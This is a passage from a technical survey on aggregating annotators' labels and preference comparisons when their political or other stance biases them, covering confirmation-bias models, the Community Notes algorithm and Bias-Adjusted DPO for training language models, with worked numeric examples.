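The annotator's term is the same for every statement, so the model measures only leniency, here a general readiness to answer "agree". This was enough to test what Luo and colleagues expected, but it could not show whether Republicans were accurate about sceptical statements and exaggerated only the worried ones. In this task, the direction of a statement is also the label annotators are trying to give, so an interaction between stance and direction would amount to a separate confusion matrix for each party. The congestion memo is different because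 its direction is obvious and the question is whether it is sound.

To combine the labels, Luo and colleagues used a second model without measured characteristics. It gives each label a score of

v × (how well the label fits the statement) + (1 − v) × (the annotator's bias towards the label),

where v, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's vigilance. They infer both bias and vigilance from the labels. Compared with MACE, an older model in which annotators sometimes answer at random, it assigned the same label to about 97 per cent of the statements.

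### Stance inferred from the labels

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, also split each judgement into a part that depends on the item and a part that depends on the annotator, but they included the item's direction. Their model applies to tasks with two labels, one of which people prefer to give to congenial items, such as "true" instead of "fake". The probability that annotator i gives item j this preferable label is

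exp(−a × [(1 − p_i)(s_j − c_i)² + p_i z_j]).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- z_j is the true label, 0 if the preferable label is correct and 1 if it isn't. The prior probability that it is 0 is π.
- c_i is the annotator's position on a scale of values from 0 to 1, for instance from very liberal to very conservative.
- s_j is the item's position on the same scale, and so plays the part of item direction.
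- p_i, between 0 and 1, is the weight the annotator gives to the true label. At 1 the annotator ignores values, and at 0 nothing but values matters.
- a, which is zero or more and the same for everyone, determines how readily annotators give the preferable label. At a = 0 they always give it, and they give it less often as a rises.

When a = 2 and the preferable label is correct, an annotator at c = 0 with p = 0.5 gives that label with certainty to an item at s = 0 and with probability 0.37 to an item at s = 1. If the preferable label is wrong, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.14.

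This formula treats evidence differently from the log-odds model. When the preferable label is incorrect, the formula multiplies its probability by exp(−a × p_i), whether or not the item suits the annotator. In the memo example, unsoundness multiplies the probability of acceptance by 0.63 on the annotator's own side and by 0.125 on the other, so no choice of parameters can reproduce the example exactly. Approval from an opponent is therefore no stronger evidence in this model than approval from an equally truth-minded supporter. Only the evidence from rejections depends on the distance between the annotator's position and the item's, and this dependence is extreme. An annotator whose position exactly matches the item's never rejects it if the preferable label is correct, so in this model a single such rejection proves that the label is incorrect.

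The algorithm estimates c_i, s_j, p_i, a and π from the labels alone, using EM with gradient descent in the M-step. Because the result depends on the starting values, Gemalmaz and Yin ran EM three times, each time starting from p_i = 0.5, π = 0.5 and a = 2. The first run started with all annotators in the middle of the scale and all items at one end, and was meant to order the annotators correctly. The second started with the items in the middle and the annotators at one end, and was meant to order the items. The third started with the annotator positions from the first run and the item positions from the second. They kept the run with the highest likelihood.

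### The gun-control experiment

Gemalmaz and Yin tested the algorithm on 12 statements about gun control, six with liberal values and six with conservative values. Annotators labeled each as a statement of fact or of opinion, whether or not they thought it was accurate or agreed with it. The factual statements came from Wikipedia, reworded to remove obvious clues such as statistics, and the opinions came from an online debating site. A separate group of 47 people judged which side would be more likely to use each statement.

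The 110 annotators, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Of these, 57 leaned liberal, 42 leaned conservative and 11 were neutral. They gave 1,320 answers, of which 107 were "I don't know", leaving 1,213 labels. Gemalmaz and Yin used the self-reported stances to check whether annotators showed any confirmation bias, but the algorithm did not use them.

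Each annotator received a score based on four kinds of mistake. Calling a conservative fact an opinion or a liberal opinion a fact raised the score, and the opposite mistakes lowered it, so a high score means favouring liberal statements. If stance matters, conservatives should have lower scores. Across all 12 statements, the correlation between conservatism and the score was −0.086 (p = 0.37). This is in the expected direction, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation and could easily be chance. Neutral annotators also had a lower average score (−0.47) than conservatives (−0.12), although they should have scored between liberals and conservatives.

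The correlation was stronger on the statements that annotators most often got wrong. It was −0.192 on the hardest statement alone, −0.255 on the hardest three (p = 0.007) and −0.221 on the hardest five (p = 0.021). People may rely on their politics when they are unsure. However, Gemalmaz and Yin used the same labels to identify the hard statements, and the sets overlap, so these results are not independent confirmations. The strongest correlation, −0.255, accounts for only 6.5 per cent of the variation.

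They compared their algorithm with seven others, none of which takes confirmation bias into account.

| Method | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing; each label counts once |
| GLAD | Annotators' skill and items' difficulty |
| Multi | Several skills per annotator, for different hidden topics |
| VI-BP | Annotators' error rates, estimated by passing probabilities around a network |
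| Minimax | A separate distribution of labels for every pair of annotator and item |
| ZenCrowd | Annotators' reliability; removes the unreliable ones |
| CBCC | Communities of annotators with similar errors, as in Venanzi and colleagues' model |

Gemalmaz and Yin tested their algorithm on 100 random samples each of 20, 50 and 80 annotators, and on all 110. It was almost always the most accurate, and its lead grew with the number of annotators.

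A test on twelve statements can show little more than that the method works on those twelve. Accuracy can change only in steps of one statement, or 8.3 percentage points. If a method labels 10 of 12 correctly, its accuracy on similar statements could be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. Two methods would differ significantly on a sign test only if one was right on at least six statements that the other got wrong, even if the reverse never happened. Resampling the annotators doesn't help, because the statements stay the same.

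The gold labels are also open to dispute. A careful reader could fail to see why the claim that gun bans reduce killings by intimate partners is labeled a fact, while the claim that easy use of guns increases firearm deaths is labeled an opinion.

It is also doubtful that correcting for politics produced the improvement. Liberals and conservatives were fairly evenly represented, so their biases, which were barely detectable, should largely have cancelled in a simple vote. The algorithm estimated 234 parameters from 1,213 labels without partial pooling, and it placed annotators and statements on whatever scale best explained the labels. That scale may have been political, or it may have reflected some other difference among annotators, such as how literally they read a claim. Gemalmaz and Yin do not report whether the inferred positions matched the self-reported ones, although they had the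 data to check.

### Simulations, and where other methods win

The simulations provide more items and known true labels. Gemalmaz and Yin generated 50 datasets for each setting, each with 25 annotators and 100 items, spread evenly over the scale of values. They generated the labels from their own formula, which gives their algorithm an advantage it might not have with real annotators.

In the first set, they varied how much annotators cared about the true label, lowering the average p_i from 0.91 to 0.20. All the methods became less accurate as annotators became more biased, but the stance model lost less accuracy than the others. In the second, they kept annotators strongly biased and varied the distribution of their values. The stance model's lead was largest when values were widely spread or polarised. When most annotators were near the middle or leaned towards one end, it did no better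 than CBCC or VI-BP.

The third set varied the parameter a, which measures annotators' reluctance to give the preferable label. VI-BP did better than the stance model at a = 1, where annotators give the preferable label to most items regardless of the true label. At a = 5, a simple majority vote could be the best method, provided the annotators' values were balanced.

The formula explains why the vote succeeds. In a large crowd with these settings and a = 5, 44 to 74 per cent of annotators give the preferable label to an item that deserves it, depending on the item's position, and 22 to 38 per cent give it to an item that doesn't. A cut-off of one half separates the two groups fairly well. At a = 2, the ranges are 64 to 88 per cent and 47 to 65 per cent, so a majority gives the preferable label to nearly every item. The other simulations use a = 2, so some of the stance model's advantage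 over the vote in them must come from correcting leniency. A vote with a cut-off of about 65 per cent would make the same correction without information about stance, but the developer would need a way to find the right cut-off.

### Choosing between measured and inferred stance

Asking annotators for their stance takes one question per topic and ensures that the scale in the model is the intended one. Inferring stance lets researchers use old datasets in which nobody asked, and it can work well when the camps behave very differently. *Exploitation of Information Propagation Patterns in Social Sensing* (Al Amin, 2017) used data on who shared which claims and who was connected to whom to separate the two sides' tweets. Its method scored 0.93 for Egypt, 0.91 for the Eurovision Song Contest and 0.92 for Donald Trump, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators who label a dozen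 assigned memos provide much less evidence of their stance.

The two approaches can be combined. The analyst can replace b_i × stance_i with a single number u_i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ × stance_i, so that the sign of each annotator's effect isn't fixed in advance. The questionnaire answer determines where the estimate starts, and the annotator's labels can move it. Given enough labels, someone who ticked the wrong box and consistently favours opposing memos would end up with a negative u_i. Item direction is usually easier to determine, since a few readers can record which side each memo takes, as Gemalmaz and Yin's 47 judges did.

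### Models for feedback on AI systems

A search in October 2026 found no stance-dependent confusion matrix fitted to feedback on AI advice. Recent models for combining human and AI judgements allow for other sources of error. *BayesJudge* (2026), which infers verdicts on pairs of answers without gold labels, gives each annotator a fixed confusion matrix and adds a term for an AI judge's tendency to favour an answer because of presentation order. This term resembles b_i, with the order in place of the memo's direction. Unlike an annotator's stance, the order can be reversed and the question asked again.

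*CARE* (2026) deals with hidden factors that several AI judges share, such as a liking for long or formal answers. The earlier models listed in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) cover annotator expertise, item difficulty, several dimensions of annotator behaviour and spammer detection, but not stance. Debiased Label Aggregation, by Wallace, Cai and colleagues, weights labels on subjective tasks by each annotator's voting pattern, and outperformed majority voting in their experiments. A voting pattern shows that an annotator often answers "sound", but not whether they do so mainly for one side's memos.

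The closest existing method may be the expertise tree, which *BayesJudge* attributes to Abels and colleagues (2023). It divides the items into regions and estimates each annotator's quality separately in each one. If the supporting and opposing memos formed two regions, each annotator would have a separate set of error rates for each side, which is equivalent to a stance-dependent confusion matrix. In 2025, Abels and Lenaerts applied this kind of local weighting to mixed crowds of people and language models to reduce bias.

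## Stance terms in ratings and pairwise comparisons

Stance-dependent confusion matrices apply to labels such as "sound" and "unsound". When annotators rate memos on a scale or choose between two, an analyst can instead treat the effect of stance as an amount added to or subtracted from a memo's quality. The best-known model of this kind selects fact-checking notes on the social network X. A newer one corrects the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train AI systems.

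### The model behind Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to select which notes to show the public. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch and later became Community Notes. At first it published a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful", so a note could be published with the approval of only one political side if few people from the other side rated it.

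Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the model that replaced this rule. It predicts annotator i's rating of note j as

predicted rating = μ + l_i + h_j + f_i × g_j,

where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms have the following meanings.

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily annotators in general rate notes as helpful.
- l_i is the annotator's leniency, which applies to every note they rate.
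- h_j is the note term, the helpfulness that remains after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The algorithm uses this number to decide on publication.
- f_i is the annotator factor, a position on a scale of viewpoints, and g_j is the note factor, a position on the same scale.

The product f_i × g_j plays the same role as stance × direction in the label model. It raises the predicted rating when the annotator and note factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm infers stance from the ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. Annotators who rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors.

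The algorithm chooses all these numbers together by penalised least squares. It minimises

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + sum of l_i² + sum of h_j²) + 0.03 × (sum of f_i² + sum of g_j²).

Without the two penalties, a note with five ratings could get an extreme score by chance. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the factors, so when viewpoint and helpfulness could explain a set of ratings equally well, the fit attributes most of the approval to viewpoint.

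### Why approval has to come from both sides

In a small example, ten annotators rate a note. Their factor is +1 if they support the note's position and −1 if they oppose it. The overall mean and leniency together predict a rating of 0.4 from everyone, so a rating of 1 leaves 0.6 to explain. With these values held fixed, the formula gives the following results.

| Ratings | Note term | Note factor |
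|---|---|---|
| 10 supporters, all "helpful" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 supporters "helpful", 5 opponents "not helpful" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 9 supporters and 1 opponent, all "helpful" | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 5 supporters and 5 opponents, all "helpful" | 0.59 | 0.00 |

In the top row, any note term and note factor that sum to about 0.6 fit the ratings. The combination with the lowest penalty puts a sixth of the total in the note term and the rest in the note factor. When opponents also approve, a large note factor would predict the wrong rating for them, so the note term has to account for the approval.

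Under the published thresholds, the algorithm shows a note on X if its note term is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. The upper threshold is hard to reach. If the overall mean is 0.5 and annotators are neither lenient nor strict, a note needs an average rating of about 0.9 across the two sides to appear.

The third row also shows a weakness, because a single opponent's approval raises the note term from 0.10 to 0.58. One careless or dishonest annotator can therefore change the term a lot when few opponents have rated the note. The earlier label model also treated an opponent's approval as the strongest evidence in a memo's favour.

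The formula reproduces the memo example exactly if the analyst works with probabilities of acceptance. The overall mean is 0.5 and leniency is zero. The memo's term is +0.175 for a sound memo and −0.175 for an unsound one, and the product of the factors is +0.275 when the annotator shares the memo's stance and −0.275 otherwise. A supporter therefore accepts a sound supporting memo with probability 0.5 + 0.175 + 0.275 = 0.95. In a pool with 90 per cent supporters, a majority vote accepted unsound supporting memos and rejected sound opposing ones. The memo terms correctly rank the sound opposing memos above the unsound supporting ones, provided that zero on the scale of viewpoints lies midway between the camps.

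The ratings don't determine where zero lies on the annotator factor scale. If an analyst adds 0.5 to every annotator's factor and subtracts half of each note's factor from its note term, every predicted rating stays the same. The penalty fixes the zero point, but it favours small factors and so pulls zero towards the average annotator. In a pool dominated by supporters, the note term can therefore retain some of their bias.

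Even when zero is placed correctly, the note term measures approval across viewpoints, not soundness. The evasive memo has a term of 0.20 and both sound memos have 0.175, so the model ranks the evasive memo first, as the balanced average does.

### The survey test

Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, tested the model with survey experiments. They showed some Twitter users a misleading post with a note and others the post alone, then asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw notes selected by the new model were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the claim. People who saw notes selected by the old 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree, the same as the average for all the notes in the survey. The model's notes seemed helpful to about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 10 points more Republicans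 than notes from the baseline methods did.

The 41 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly due to chance. The survey also covered only 38 notes. In April 2022, they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in a second survey and found a reduction of 26 per cent. That survey did not include notes selected by the old rule, so the evidence that the model does better than a vote comes from the first survey.

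In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the annotated posts. These results show that the selected notes persuaded people of both parties. They are weaker evidence that the notes were correct, because the surveys measured agreement with claims and did not check the notes against an independent standard.

### A second axis of disagreement

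A single factor can represent only one way in which annotators disagree. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but on the small 2022 dataset it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, gave each annotator and note two factors and refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million annotators.

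They first checked that the second factor was real by predicting ratings left out of the fit. On a later, smaller release of the data, the typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings, two factors did no better than none.

In a stricter test, Andreou and Sirivianos checked whether the second factor represents a viewpoint or only the subject of the notes. They removed all notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine, estimated annotators' positions from eight other topics, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two removed topics. The second factor reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did. Annotators' judgements on unrelated topics therefore helped to predict how they would rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine.

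The first axis resembles the left-right divide. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. But they did not measure trust directly, and region, language or leniency could explain part of the pattern.

Notes that divide annotators on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political disagreement, X published 71.5 per cent of the fifth with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of the fifth with the most. For example, left-wing and right-wing annotators who trust health agencies may both accept a vaccine note, while people on both sides who distrust the agencies reject it.

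A two-factor model would not publish these notes under the current rule, because their note terms are low in both fits. Across all notes with little political division, the average note term falls from 0.79 in the least divisive fifth to 0.58 in the most divisive fifth in the one-factor fit, and from 0.80 to 0.56 in the two-factor fit. Some of the notes may be less helpful. The one-factor fit does not capture that one group of annotators likes them, so it represents a note that divides people as one that appeals weakly to everyone.

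Similarly, two supporters of the congestion charge may disagree about a memo because one trusts the city's traffic forecasts and the other doesn't. A model that includes only their stance on the charge will treat this disagreement as noise or as a flaw in the memo. An analyst can check for a missing factor as Andreou and Sirivianos did, by testing whether adding one improves predictions of held-out ratings.

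### Rewarding annotators for agreement

All these models treat a rating as the annotator's own opinion, which is doubtful if annotators gain something by agreeing with the result. Agreement already mattered in the 2022 algorithm, which discarded annotators before its final fit if their early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66 per cent of the time. It also filtered out people who wrote poor notes. Together, these filters removed about half of the annotators and ratings.

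In September 2022, the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when an annotator's rating matches the eventual verdict on a note and falls when it doesn't. New annotators need a minimum score before they can write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the factors week by week to see how behaviour changed. They defined the minority as annotators on the less populated side of the scale.

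| Measure | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators in the minority | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average size of a minority annotator's factor | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between f × g and the rating, for 1,202 annotators active in both periods | 0.792 | 0.525 |

Viewpoint became less predictive of these annotators' ratings. The share of minority annotators' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other annotators.

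Alimohammadi and colleagues explain the drift with a model of conformity in which

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict.

The weight ρ on an annotator's own opinion lies between 0 and 1 and is assumed to be lower for controversial notes. Suppose an opponent of the congestion charge would rate an unsound memo supporting it 0.05, but expects the crowd to rate the memo 1, or sound. With ρ = 0.6, the opponent reports 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43. This makes the annotator look less partisan and raises the memo's estimated quality, although nobody thinks better of the memo. A stance model fitted to such ratings underestimates the effect of prior agreement, because ρ multiplies that effect too, and the model cannot recover the opinions that annotators withheld.

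This study is observational, and other things changed at about the same time: the programme relaxed its definition of a helpful note, new annotators joined, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Established annotators shifted further than newcomers, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the model's average squared error on the ratings it was fitted to also more than doubled, and a worse fit, whatever its cause, will weaken the correlation in the table.

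In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) interpret a similar drift more favourably. They examined the earlier switch from the 84 per cent rule to the factor model at the end of February 2022. Over the next seven months, the factors of both annotators and notes became less clearly divided into two camps, and this also held for annotators who were active before and after the switch. Bertani and colleagues conclude that rewarding agreement across viewpoints reduced polarisation.

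The other measures gave mixed results. The share of negative relationships among annotators rose from 32 to 39 per cent, although these relationships followed the division between camps less closely. Outside readers who judged 80 notes from each period rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155).

An annotator's factor gets smaller whether they become more open-minded or start hiding disagreement, so we can't tell from the factors alone which happened in either study. But the February change rewarded notes for appealing to both sides, whereas Rating Impact rewarded annotators for predicting the verdict, which gives them a clearer reason to hide what they think. A developer could test for conformity by collecting some ratings that never affect an annotator's pay or standing and comparing them with the rest.

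Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging annotators by how predictable their ratings are instead of how often they agree with others. After a first fit, they calculate the average squared difference between each annotator's ratings and the model's predictions, and refit the model with each annotator weighted by the inverse of this error. An annotator who consistently holds a minority view keeps their influence, since the model predicts their disagreement. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error of predictions one week ahead by 5.7 per cent and the median error by 28 per cent.

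However, a model that predicts ratings better does not necessarily estimate quality better. An annotator who approves everything from their own side and rejects everything from the other is perfectly predictable, so the method would give them a very large weight, even though their ratings contain no information about which notes are good.

### A bias term for pairwise comparisons

The standard Bradley–Terry model has no place for an annotator's preference for one side. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how rankings can turn people's prejudices into lasting disadvantages for a group. A 2024 paper by Ferrara and four colleagues, *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, dealt with this problem by adding one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting model, BARP, sets

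P(annotator i prefers A to B) = σ[q(A) − q(B) + θ_i × (d(A) − d(B))],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the curve that turns log-odds into a probability. As before, q is quality. The analyst declares an attribute in advance, and d is 1 for an item that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. The coefficient θ_i is the annotator's bias towards the attribute in log-odds. An annotator with θ_i = 1.2 chooses the item with the attribute 77 per cent of the time when the two are equally good.

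The bias term disappears when both items have the attribute or neither does, so these comparisons show differences in quality without that bias. Comparisons in which only one item has the attribute show how annotators differ in their preference for it. The analyst fits the q and θ values together by maximum likelihood.

### Bias-Adjusted DPO

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, brought this term into the training of language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula given earlier for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its probability before training times exp(β × reward). Solving for the reward gives

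reward = (1/β) × ln(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each request.

The constant cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. The difference in reward between the answer an annotator chose and the one they rejected is therefore

u = (1/β) × [ln(after/before) for the chosen answer − ln(after/before) for the rejected answer].

DPO adjusts the language model to minimise the average of −ln σ(u), which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Bias-Adjusted DPO minimises

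−ln σ[u + θ_i × (d(chosen) − d(rejected))]

instead, and estimates the θ values at the same time. If every θ is zero, the result is ordinary DPO.

The extra term changes how much the language model learns from each comparison. DPO weights each update by σ(−u), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when u is 0. The extra term changes this weight to σ(−u − θ_i) if only the chosen answer has the attribute. For an annotator with θ_i = 1.2, the starting weight is 0.23 when they chose the answer with the attribute and 0.77 when they chose the one without it. A choice against the annotator's bias therefore counts more than three times as much at the start as a choice that follows it. If both answers have the attribute, the starting weight is still 0.5.

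There are three variants, which differ in how they represent the biases:

- The pooled variant estimates a single θ for everyone, and so works when the developer doesn't know who made each comparison.
- The per-annotator variant estimates every θ_i separately. Each one changes only when its own annotator's comparisons come up, so the average bias changes slowly. With 227 annotators and plain gradient descent, it changes 227 times more slowly than in the shared-mean variant.
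- The shared-mean variant sets θ_i to an average plus a personal deviation. Every comparison that crosses the divide updates the average, while the deviations capture how annotators differ.

The annotators' average preference for an attribute matters most for the trained system. A language model writes one set of answers for everybody, without information about which annotator will judge them, so it can learn a bias common to the whole pool but not one annotator's departure from it. The comparisons don't determine how much of the average preference is bias and how much reflects quality. Ferrara and colleagues started training with all biases at zero in their experiments. The bias coefficients then accounted for most of the pool's preference for the attribute, and the language model used the attribute about as often as before.

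### Planted biases and real annotators

Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with known biases to measure how much bias the method removes. They took pairs of answers from an existing dataset and signed each answer with a first name that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. On average, the simulated annotators favoured names that suggested women and Black people by about 1.0 log-odds, although 20 of the 60 favoured names that suggested white people over those that suggested Black people.

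They also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators on 10,461 pairs of answers. For this dataset, they declared length as the attribute and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. They trained two language models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| What they measured | Before training | DPO | Pooled | Shared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
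| Woman's name, 0.5B model | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| Woman's name, 8B model | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| Black person's name, 0.5B model | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Black person's name, 8B model | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Answer length in tokens, 0.5B model | 289 | 385 | 341 | 335 |
| Answer length in tokens, 8B model | 310 | 378 | 344 | 347 |

After DPO training, the model almost always did what the annotators had only moderately preferred. Bias-Adjusted DPO removed 81 to 95 per cent of the change in names and about half of the increase in length. The simulated comparisons were generated with the same formula that the method fits, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether real prejudices follow the formula.

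The race result is the closest of these to a dispute between supporters and opponents, because the simulated annotators disagreed about which names to favour. Their biases averaged 1.13 log-odds in the generated data, but some of them voted the other way, so the pool favoured a Black person's name by 0.70 log-odds when two answers differed only in the name. The pooled variant estimated a bias of 0.62 to 0.68, and the rest of the bias stayed in the language model. This may explain why the correction was less complete for race than for gender in the smaller model.

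The shared-mean variant produced almost the same language models as the pooled one, but it also estimated each annotator's bias. These estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The pooled variant assigned every annotator the same bias, and its predictions were no better than chance for the 20 annotators who leaned the other way on race.

With real annotators, it is harder to tell whether the correction was the right size, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also tested how well each trained model's implicit rewards predicted human choices in new comparisons. After DPO, the small model's predictions were 12.6 percentage points more accurate for pairs that differed in length than for other pairs, which suggests the model had learned to reward length. Bias-Adjusted DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points in the pooled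 variant and 0.1 in the shared-mean variant. For the larger model, the gap fell from 9.5 points to between 3 and 5. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length directly, removed more of the extra length but turned the gap negative, so it seems to have overcorrected.

They repeated the analysis for formatting, measured by whether an answer used Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown, but it opened a gap of nearly 7 points in both models. Bias-Adjusted DPO closed the gap in the small model and halved it in the larger one, though the larger model's result is too uncertain to be sure of an improvement.

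An automatic judge's scores showed no loss of quality where the researchers could separate those scores from the attribute. But the method corrects only biases the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two biases in the names, the other stayed in the language model, and the declared one was also corrected less completely.

### Supporters and opponents comparing memos

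The analyst adapts the model to stance by setting d to 1 for a memo that supports the policy and 0 for one that opposes it. Then θ is positive for a typical supporter and negative for a typical opponent.

Suppose a supporting memo is worse than an opposing one by 0.5 log-odds, so that an annotator with no stance would choose it 38 per cent of the time. Supporters have a bias of +1.2 and opponents have a bias of −1.2. The log-odds that each group chooses the supporting memo are

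- supporters: −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, which is a probability of 67 per cent
- opponents: −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7, which is a probability of 15 per cent.

A pool with 80 per cent supporters chooses the supporting memo 57 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.15), so it prefers the worse memo. An evenly divided pool chooses that memo 41 per cent of the time. This gets the order right but understates the difference, because a preference of 41 to 59 corresponds to −0.36 log-odds, compared with the true difference of −0.5.

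The difference shrinks because pooling averages the two groups' percentages instead of their log-odds. Their log-odds are 0.7 and −1.7, and the midpoint is exactly −0.5. A model with a bias term for each annotator works in log-odds, so it can recover the full difference from either pool, given enough comparisons and the assumption that the two groups' biases are equal and opposite.

Training enlarges these differences. The table below shows what would happen if the language model wrote both kinds of memo equally often at first, every pair differed in the same way, and the developer then optimised with β = 5.

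| Source of the estimate | Estimated advantage of the supporting memo | Supporting memos after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pool with 80 per cent supporters | +0.26 | 79% |
| Evenly divided pool | −0.36 | 14% |
| Model with equal and opposite biases | −0.50 | 8% |

Balancing the annotator pool by stance prevents most of the damage from stance-dependent error. The stance term makes a large correction in an unbalanced pool and a smaller one after balancing.

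Bias-Adjusted DPO would not produce the bottom row if the developer used it as Ferrara and colleagues did. In their setup, the average bias coefficient absorbs any preference for the attribute that runs through the whole pool. It would therefore absorb the supporting memos' real disadvantage too, and the language model would go on writing about half of its memos in favour of the policy. To avoid this, a developer who has recorded stances can leave out the shared average and set

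θ_i = t × stance_i + personal deviation,

where stance_i is +1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, t is the typical strength of the bias (1.2 in this example), and partial pooling keeps the deviations small. This version assumes that an annotator midway between the two sides is unbiased, which is a choice the developer makes and not something the comparisons establish.

This adaptation to stance is untested. Ferrara and colleagues' tests on real annotators covered only length and formatting. A program can count words or find a heading without error, and readers rarely have convictions about either. It is harder for a program to detect whether a memo supports a policy, and the memo's stance may be correlated with real differences in quality, since one side of a dispute can have better arguments. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the next test use a dataset with identified annotators and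 a social attribute, such as a persona or a variety of language. To test stance, the dataset would also need to include each annotator's position on the question.

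## What the labels can determine without gold labels

Several of the models described so far rely on an assumption that a developer cannot test using the labels, such as that the neutral point lies midway between the two sides. Whether a developer can avoid such assumptions depends on which quantities are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if a developer with unlimited data, who would therefore know the exact distribution of the labels, could work out its value. If two values would produce the same distribution, collecting more labels cannot show which is right.

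### Three annotators and two classes

If three annotators label every memo "sound" or "unsound", there are eight possible combinations of labels. Their probabilities add up to 1, so unlimited data would give the developer seven independent numbers. The Dawid–Skene model also has seven unknowns: the share of sound memos and two acceptance rates for each annotator. With two annotators, there would be five unknowns and only three independent numbers, so infinitely many solutions would fit.

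Having enough numbers does not guarantee a unique solution. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, work out when one exists for a simpler version of the model, in which half of the memos are sound and each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. They define an annotator's reliability as

r = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two annotators' errors are independent, then

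2 × (share of memos on which they agree) − 1 = r₁ × r₂.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of memos, Ana and Cal on 66 per cent, and Ben and Cal on 62 per cent. The pairwise products of their reliabilities are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her reliability, 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so her reliability is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 per cent and Cal 70 per cent.

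This calculation fails if Cal guesses at random. Both products involving Cal are then zero, and the developer knows only that Ana's and Ben's reliabilities multiply to 0.48. Ana and Ben could be right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or 98 and 75 per cent. Agreement rates also don't determine the sign of the reliabilities. Three annotators who were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three who were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three annotators have nonzero reliability and the average reliability is positive. The developer has to assume that the average is positive, because the labels can't be used to check it.

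The problem with the sign is an example of label swapping. If the developer swaps the names of the two classes in the full model, replaces the share of sound memos π with 1 − π, and swaps each annotator's two acceptance rates, every combination of labels keeps the same probability. Assuming that annotators are better than chance on average selects one of the two versions.

An average reliability only slightly better than chance is enough in theory but not in practice. Bonald and Combes show that if two annotators are reliable, two are reliably wrong, and everyone else is close to guessing, it is hard to tell which pair is which. An evenly divided pool can be worse. When the Dawid–Skene model sorts memos by direction, as it can in the memo example, supporters appear to have a reliability of 0.55 and opponents −0.55. The average is exactly zero, so the developer cannot use the assumption of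 a better-than-chance average to decide which class to call "sound".

### Triples and pairs of annotators

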